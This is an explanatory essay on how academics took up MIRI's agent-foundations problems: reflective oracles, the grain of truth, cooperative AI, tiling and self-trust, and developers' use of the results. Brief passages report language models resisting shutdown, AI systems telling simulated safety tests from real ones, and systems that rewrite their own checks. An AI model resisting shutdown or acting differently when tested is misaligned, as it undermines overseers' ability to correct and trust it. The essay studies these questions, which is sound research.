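An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, where *u*₀ and *u*₁ are the actions' values on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, which become 1 and 0.75 on the scale. The program then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle reports that this is not above 1/2, and the agent chooses action 0.

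In Matching Pennies, let *q* be the chance that the second player chooses heads. The first player's formula simplifies to *q*, so the first player chooses heads if *q* is above 1/2 and tails if *q* is below. The second player does the reverse. The only consistent solution is for both to choose heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle under which they play it.

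### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had their own question that this construction could answer. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, learn about each other from experience, and always do what seems best given their beliefs. They proved that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs assign positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do.

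The hard part is finding beliefs that satisfy this condition. A player needs a list of strategies that others might use, and since the others are reasoning in the same way, the list has to include the best responses to beliefs about the list itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, a best response is also on the list. But if someone adds tit for tat, the best response is no longer on the list. Adding that response too would change the players' beliefs, which might change their best responses again.

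Only small lists of this kind were known, and several papers had proved that larger ones with certain natural properties were impossible. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who designed AIXI, included the problem in a set of open questions in 2009.

Leike, then at the Australian National University, and two co-authors from MIRI solved it with a list of every strategy that a program can compute using one reflective oracle. The list includes every strategy that ordinary programs can compute. A program with the oracle can also represent beliefs about the whole list and compare actions as described above, so the list includes the best responses too.

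They also showed that a computer can approximate such an oracle. At stage *k*, their procedure answers the first *k* questions to a precision of 1/2ᵏ and runs the relevant programs for *k* steps to look for wrong answers. If it can't extend its answers to the next stage, it backtracks. Every answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell how close the current answers are. In 2016 professors criticized MIRI's papers on logical uncertainty for guarantees of this kind, but UAI, a refereed conference on reasoning under uncertainty, accepted the grain of truth paper the same year. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem was already about what happens eventually, so the weakness mattered less here.

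The 2016 paper also covers players who don't know what game they are in, for whom ordinary learning can fail. Suppose one player in Matching Pennies keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the other always chooses heads. Either could win every round by changing, but each believes that any change would bring a reward of 0 forever, so neither tries it and learns otherwise. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players who do this explore enough to end up close to a Nash equilibrium. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, contains the proofs.

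### Reflective oracles in 2025

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the original paper hadn't correctly stated or proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own version of the problem, where the players know the game and simply act on their beliefs. They supplied the proof.

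They also explained why the earlier impossibility results don't apply to their solution. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had argued in 2001 that rational players randomize only when two actions are exactly equal in value. If someone changes the payoffs by tiny random amounts, exact ties almost never happen, so the players stop randomizing and fail to learn to predict each other. The argument needs payoffs that can be any real number, including numbers no program could represent. With payoffs that programs can compute, the oracle's answers are flexible enough to produce an exact tie.

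The least realistic assumption is that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it might hold for people who share a culture or for the parts of a single mind.

Another paper, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), tested a simpler way of making AIXI part of its world. AIXI normally predicts only what it will observe. The variant predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter proved that if an adversary chooses the actions, the variant can fail to learn even a world that just repeats each action back as a reward. A standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any world without randomness. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. A version of AIXI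 with a reflective oracle avoids the difficulty, and they call it "perhaps underappreciated".

The largest continuation came from Google in November 2025. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are uncertain about their own behavior as well as the world's. Twelve of its thirteen authors work in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, though some also hold university posts, and the other is Hutter.

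Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is certain to choose as it does, and a 20% chance that the opponent chooses at random. The probability that they make the same choice is then 0.9. With the usual payoffs, an evidential reasoner cooperates when this probability is above two thirds, so the agent cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple explanations produces such beliefs, because a world that runs one program twice has a shorter description than a world that runs two unrelated programs.

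They proved that these agents converge to a state in which each does nearly the best it can by its own beliefs. They also proved that for any fixed way of behaving, some beliefs make it the best choice, which weakens the guarantee. They extended reflective oracles to these agents and built an alternative that answers questions about one shared prediction model. Unlike a reflective oracle, the alternative doesn't assign made-up outputs to programs that never finish, but it requires all the agents to start with the same beliefs and lets them plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

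Meulemans and colleagues compare their agents to today's large AI models, which also predict both actions and observations. This gives machine learning researchers a reason they didn't have in 2015 to read about reflective oracles. But Hutter co-wrote all three of the 2025 papers, so the idea hasn't spread far from its origins.

### The questions that stayed open

None of this work answers MIRI's questions about successors. Meulemans and colleagues leave safe self-modification for later, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how an agent with unlimited computing power would treat recursive self-improvement. Such an agent has little use for a smarter successor. Demski similarly objected that the oracle lets the agent look ahead to its successor's decisions. Researchers used reflective oracles for games and not for tiling partly because the oracles solve the problem in games but assume away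 much of the one in tiling, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.

Google's researchers also avoided logical counterfactuals, on the grounds that nobody has yet defined them mathematically. Their agent is unsure which program it is running, and considers the possible programs that would take each action instead of supposing that a known program gives an output it doesn't give.

Causal graphs give a cleaner comparison, because the same researcher applied them to both problems. Tom Everitt helped develop the diagrams that show an agent's incentives, and he also co-wrote the 2023 paper that puts decision theories into graphs. Researchers can check the causal arrows in an incentive diagram by experiment, but not the logical arrows that functional decision theory needs, and the work stops where they can no longer check an answer.

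### Seven problems compared

The table compares the problems on five features. Academics adopted the four in the upper rows and largely neglected the rest.

| Problem | Academic literature before 2010 | Agreed test of success | Publishable partial results | Dedicated grants | Evident link to existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between programs | Yes | Yes | Many | Yes | Only since about 2025 |
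| Incentives | On the diagrams, not on shutdown | Yes, within a given model | Many | Yes, large | Yes |
| Imperfect recall | Yes | Yes | Many | Yes, but decades later | Yes |
| Bounded rationality | Yes | For choice, not for logical uncertainty | Many | None known | Yes |
| Tiling agents | On self-improving programs, not on self-trust | Only in toy cases | A few | Small | Only since about 2026 |
| Logical counterfactuals | Yes, mostly in philosophy | Only in toy cases | A few | None known | No |
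| Reflective stability | On self-improving programs | For goals, not for ways of deciding | Some | None known | Only since about 2026 |

Whether a problem had partial results best separates the adopted problems from the ignored ones, but this is nearly circular, because academics can hardly adopt a problem without publishing partial results on it. Whether it had an agreed test of success is the next best criterion, and it also explains some differences within a single row. Academics studied whether an agent would keep its goals, which they could express in ordinary models, more than whether it would keep its way of deciding. They continued the older work on bounded rationality but mostly ignored logical uncertainty.

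The other columns have more exceptions. Research on incentives had almost no earlier literature on shutdown to draw on, and cooperation between programs had no practical use for decades. Bounded rationality flourished without a dedicated grant from the funders who supported the other problems.

### Testing the explanations

Logical counterfactuals are the best evidence that tractability explains which problems academics adopted, since nobody has produced a general method for them in more than a decade. The strongest counterexample is Fallenstein and Kumar's proof-assistant paper, which made real progress on self-trust, with working software that impressed an outside specialist, but hardly anyone built on it.

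The grain of truth paper is the strongest evidence that publishability explains which problems academics adopted. It got a device for self-reference into a refereed AI conference by answering a question from economics. But referees also accepted the proof-assistant paper, and TARK's referees accepted logical induction. A publication shows other researchers that they could publish on a problem, but it doesn't give them a reason to work on it.

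Earlier academic roots explain well why computer scientists adopted imperfect recall, which game theorists had been writing about since 1953. They don't explain why Berkeley's computer scientists took up corrigibility within about a year of MIRI's paper. Logical uncertainty is almost as hard to explain this way, because its roots go back to 1950 but very few computer scientists work on it now.

The best evidence that funding explains which problems academics adopted is the money that helped research on incentives grow at Berkeley. The strongest counterexample is again imperfect recall, where most of the ideas came long before the grants. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI is a weaker counterexample than its size suggests. It paid for MIRI's own staff, so it can't show what professors would have done with similar sums, and MIRI described the 2016 grant as money for its machine learning agenda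 as well as for agent foundations.

A link to existing systems helps explain the interest in incentives, since recommendation systems were already an example, but it doesn't explain the interest in cooperation between programs. Economists proved the main theorems about such cooperation long before any AI system could read another's code.

The pairs suggest instead that academics take up a problem when their field already has a similar question and a way to tell whether someone has answered it. The grain of truth problem is the strongest evidence for this. The five-and-ten problem is the main counterexample, because computer scientists have mostly ignored it even though it has an exact statement and an obvious right answer. They may see it as a puzzle about one peculiar program, with no wider question behind it.

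Seven problems are too few to show which features explain adoption. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so several explanations will fit any seven cases. The features also tend to occur together. A problem with an old literature has established tests of success and referees who understand them, and both make it easier to win a grant. Anyone who classifies the problems now also knows which ones succeeded, which can bias the classification, and small changes in classification affect the conclusion. If logical uncertainty counted as a separate problem, for example, earlier academic roots would look like a weaker explanation.

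Tiling may be a fairer test, because no one yet knows whether computer scientists will adopt it. Systems that rewrite their own checks now exist, so the problem now has a link to practice, but there is still no agreed way to judge success. If computer scientists take it up anyway, the lack of an agreed standard probably mattered less than it appears to from the pairs.

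## Whether the safety purpose survived in the academic versions

If academics take up problems that resemble questions they already study, those problems may lose their connection to safety. A paper may keep the problem but leave out why it matters for safety, replace it with a related problem that is easier to solve, or solve it without anyone using the answer to make an AI system safer. Leaving out the motive does the least damage, because readers who know it can supply it themselves.

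Some authors leave out the safety motive on purpose. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors published a survey of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained that much of its academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. The survey wasn't about agent foundations, but it shows that a paper's introduction may not show what its authors care about. Comparing how researchers describe the same work to different readers is more informative.

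### Two agendas on cooperation

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit. The Center describes its aim in *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* as reducing the risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, especially suffering that AI systems cause deliberately. In his introduction, Clifton argues more broadly for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation among AI systems that change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The Center also argues that more cooperative AI would benefit everybody who cares about the long-run future. The safety community had therefore already broadened the motive before any academic referee saw it.

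One of Clifton's examples, from the political scientist Robert Powell, is about two countries that both want a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, the first country would win a war with probability 0.7, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 20. The expected value of fighting is then 70 − 20 = 50 for the first country and 30 − 20 = 10 for the second. If both trust the same war simulator and let one simulated war decide who gets the territory, the expected values are 70 and 30. Both do better than by fighting, but only if each can commit to giving up the territory if it loses the simulated war.

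Clifton is interested in program equilibrium because AI systems that can inspect each other might make commitments of this kind. He also worries that they might hurry to commit to carrying out threats, like drivers in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, so each has a reason to throw out the steering wheel first. Transparency could let others catch such a commitment early, but it could also encourage one, since throwing out the wheel works only if the other driver sees it.

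Conitzer and Oesterheld presented their 2023 agenda, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, at AAAI. It cites Clifton, and its first sentence is about AI safety. They describe the 2010 "flash crash", when the Dow Jones index fell about 9% in a very short time and trading algorithms played a major role. They expect more such accidents as AI systems take over cars, power grids and weapons.

They also argue that making each AI system share human goals isn't enough. In their example, two AI agents each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half. People care only about the quality of the whole service, which equals the quality of its worse half. Each agent cares about this too, but also gets 4 bonus points for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if both choose the same.

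- If both choose 7, each scores 7 + 2 = 9.
- If one drops to 6, it scores 6 + 4 = 10 and the other scores 6.
- The other does best to drop to 5, which gives it 5 + 4 = 9.

Each agent keeps gaining by undercutting the other until both choose 0 and score 2. This is the game's only equilibrium, even though neither agent's score differs from the true quality by more than 4. With more quality levels, the same collapse happens to agents whose goals are arbitrarily close to people's.

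The motive therefore survived, but the list of problems changed. Clifton writes that AI could change how powerful actors deal with each other, because AI systems may be able to make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. Conitzer and Oesterheld's agenda has sections on repeated games, disarmament, copies, reading code, self-locating beliefs and the choice among equilibria, but none on successors or extortion. An agenda doesn't list everything its authors work on, but the absence of successors fits the rest of the academic literature.

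### What Conitzer tells safety organizations

The Future of Life Institute asks researchers why they care about "AI existential safety". In his answer, on the institute's page *Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer expects AI systems to interact with each other more and more, with little chance for people to step in. He says that if each system stubbornly pursues its own objectives, the outcome could be far worse for everyone than if they cooperated. He doesn't mention extinction, although the question is about existential safety.

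Conitzer describes FOCAL's goal as creating "foundations of game theory appropriate for advanced, autonomous AI agents", with a focus on cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation used the same words when it announced the laboratory. According to the announcement, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Polaris Ventures, would give $3 million in addition to the foundation's own grant. Conitzer thus describes his purpose to a safety organization much as he and Oesterheld described it at AAAI.

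FOCAL's technical papers put less emphasis on safety. Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper on forgetful players begins with poker and other practical uses of forgetting, and only then mentions simulating an AI to check that it will be trustworthy in the real world. Their 2024 paper also lists such tests last. Neither introduction mentions existential risk.

This changes the emphasis but not the problem. The theorems about how hard it is to find a good plan apply equally to a poker program and to an AI that can't tell whether it is being tested. A safety researcher who finds a version written for game theorists loses nothing by reading it.

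### An operating system instead of an intelligence explosion

The contrast is sharper for MIRI's work on self-trust. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares whose stated concern is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass people. Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents probably won't base all their behavior on proofs, but consider proofs the best formal model available for reasoning about smarter successors.

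Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, don't mention advanced AI. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. They consider two rules for accepting updates:

- The system accepts an update only with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and only if it keeps the replacement mechanism unchanged or removes it. The designers then have to verify the proof checker just once.
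- The system accepts an update that changes the replacement mechanism, provided it comes with a proof that the new version is safe, including whatever it may later install.

Under the more permissive rule, the designers face the tiling problem. To show that a system stays safe through ten updates, they must show that every new version it accepts stays safe through the remaining nine. Model polymorphism covers all these steps with a single argument.

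So Fallenstein and Kumar kept the problem but left out the safety motive. One adviser in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review was skeptical of the problem's importance for AI but thought the file example "seems like a natural problem". Another noticed only "brief allusions" to safety. Kumar restored the motive in *Formal Methods for Reflective Reasoning* (2017), his slides about his Future of Life Institute grant, where he explained that AI systems may have to rely on agents more powerful than themselves, both their successors and other agents around them.

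According to MIRI, Fallenstein worried that researchers who studied only the mathematics would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. When she and Kumar built the software, they ran into difficulties that the theory hadn't revealed. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one statement apply to many types of object.

### What program equilibrium leaves out

Research on program equilibrium changed the problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld admit that the approach "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason". The theory assumes that the people who choose the programs are rational, but it requires only that the programs run. Oesterheld's simulating program, for example, needs no beliefs about the world and no theory of choice.

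The theory therefore shows that two designers could submit cooperative programs and have no reason to switch, but not that an AI system that works out its own strategy would end up cooperating. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms learned mutual defection, both in repeated games and in games between programs. This matters for safety because developers mostly train AI systems instead of writing their strategies by hand.

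Conitzer and Oesterheld reply that the designers' point of view may be appropriate, since people are the designers. That is reasonable for a company that gives its trading software a fixed rule, but less convincing for a system that keeps choosing strategies after its release. Conitzer and Oesterheld would also like a learning system that discovers cooperative programs for itself.

They take the agent's point of view elsewhere in the same paper. In the trust game, one player may give $10 to another, who receives three times as much and may then return some of it. A selfish second player would keep all $30, so the first player gives nothing. Suppose both are AI agents and the first can simulate the second before deciding. When the second agent receives $30, it doesn't know whether it is in the simulation.

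Let *s* be the probability that the second player is in the simulation, and suppose it can either keep everything or return $15. If it returns $15 in the simulation, the first player gives it the money in the real game, where it ends up with $15, assuming it returns $15 there too. It also ends up with $15 if it is already in the real game. If it keeps everything, it gets $30 in the real game, but in the simulation it loses the first player's trust and gets nothing. Keeping everything is therefore worth an expected $30(1 − *s*), so returning $15 is better if *s* is above 1/2.

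To find *s*, the agent needs a theory of self-locating belief and an estimate of how often the first player runs simulations. Both concern how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it acts in, which is close to MIRI's original interest. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of agents that learn from auctions among hypotheses is also about the agent's own reasoning. FOCAL kept working on this question, but most of the literature on program equilibrium leaves it out.

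### Does academic framing select easier questions?

Critics argue that academic work systematically dilutes the original problems. They say referees want results they can check, so researchers fix the agent, its options and its goal in advance. The model then leaves out whatever made the original problem difficult, such as an agent's ability to change how it makes decisions. Later papers extend the model instead of returning to the original problem, and eventually the field works on the easier question instead.

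Most research on shutdown leaves out whether an agent would build obedient successors, which supports the charge that the academic versions lost the safety purpose. Program equilibrium supports it too. Imperfect recall is a weaker example because the problem originated with game theorists.

Academics often simplified the problems in ways that removed the difficulty of self-trust. MIRI also simplified its problems, for example by studying agents that act only on proofs, which it doubted anyone would build, but it chose simplifications that kept this difficulty.

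The academic versions also brought more scrutiny. Outside reviewers found gaps in one of MIRI's proofs in 2016, and the Zürich group corrected a mistake about program cooperation that had stood for four years. The academic versions brought students too, since CAIF's announcement of FOCAL invited applications for doctoral and postdoctoral places. Some researchers also acknowledged what they had left out. Conitzer and Oesterheld, for example, name the missing question and refer readers to Demski and Garrabrant.

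There is little sign that the easier questions drew people away from the harder ones, which is how dilution would do the most harm. Very few computer scientists worked on tiling before FOCAL existed, and a student who came to Carnegie Mellon to study game theory probably wouldn't otherwise have studied Löb's theorem. But an academic literature can give funders and students the impression that someone is working on the original problem.

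### Critch's ranking

Andrew Critch worked at MIRI before he moved to Berkeley, so he knew both versions firsthand. His *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) scored ten research areas on, among other things, how much new contributions would help prevent existential catastrophe and how much people concerned about such a catastrophe would learn from studying the area. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

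| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (understanding how trained systems work) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Limiting side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
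| Learning among several agents | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Critch gave agent foundations his highest score for educational value but only 3 out of 10 for helpfulness. He counted decision theory, game theory and bounded rationality as parts of the area, so the scores don't show that he preferred MIRI's version to the academic one. He took most of his examples from MIRI, Conitzer's group (then at Duke) and Joseph Halpern's group at Cornell. He thought MIRI made about half of the world's progress in the area, and that academic work on it hadn't grown much in the previous five years.

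He valued the area because small errors in the theory of agents could matter a great deal at scale. Suppose AI systems perform an operation a million times, and each time could cause a disaster. To be just 55% sure that none does, people need to be about 99.99994% sure of each, because 0.9999994 to the power of a million is about 0.55.

His low score for helpfulness reflected a concern that a better understanding of decisions could also be misused, for example by advertisers who want to control public opinion, more than any objection to abstraction. He therefore recommended applying the results to interpretability, fairness, social choice and accountability. By this standard, whether a theorem is helpful depends more on how researchers apply it than on the purpose stated in the paper's introduction.

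Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and later advised Open Philanthropy, disagreed with the ranking. He argued that if developers could control what their AI systems try to do, this would directly reduce the risk, and that firms, markets and democracies could then handle many of the conflicts between systems. He asked which remaining problems technical research could solve.

Critch later answered that giving every individual a stronger AI assistant wouldn't automatically make society safer, and might speed up destructive competition. He thought an existential catastrophe was more likely to come from other problems than from individual systems having the wrong goals. Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of the two-part service makes a similar point. Critch, at least, didn't regard cooperation as a weaker substitute for the real safety problem, though he had written several papers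 on cooperation and so had a stake in the answer.

### Have AI developers used the results?

No published account from 2025 or 2026 shows an AI company using these results to decide how to train, test or release a system. The table lists the closest cases.

| Problem | Closest thing to use in 2025 and 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between programs | University experiments in which language models read and write programs | Agents in real use that rely on each other's code |
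| Incentives | South Korean research that applies causal influence diagrams to language-model agents | An AI company that relies on the method |
| Imperfect recall | FOCAL's benchmark, which includes simulated safety tests | A way to keep an AI from recognizing real tests |
| Logical uncertainty | Small language models trained against a trader that looks for inconsistent probabilities | Any use in a safety check |
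| Tiling agents and reflective stability | Theoretical work on checks for systems that edit themselves | A working system that uses a tiling result |
| Logical counterfactuals | None | A general method |

Researchers at DeepMind and Google did some of the theoretical work, but a company can publish a theory without using it in its products. DeepMind researchers stopped three language models from resisting shutdown by giving them clearer instructions, without needing utility indifference or the off-switch game.

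Companies don't publish all their safety procedures, so some may be using the theory without disclosing it. The theory may also just be at an early stage. In a December 2023 talk to an audience interested in AI safety, Conitzer described two Amazon sellers whose software set the price of a biology book. One kept its price just below the other's, and the other charged about 1.27 times its rival's price, so the prices rose with each round and reached roughly $24 million before someone stopped it. He presented cooperation through shared source code as a possible remedy for such interactions, but called it "very theoretical" and probably very brittle.

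Academic framing can't be the main reason that developers haven't used the results. MIRI kept the safety purpose at the center of its work on tiling and logical counterfactuals, and developers show no sign of having used that work either.
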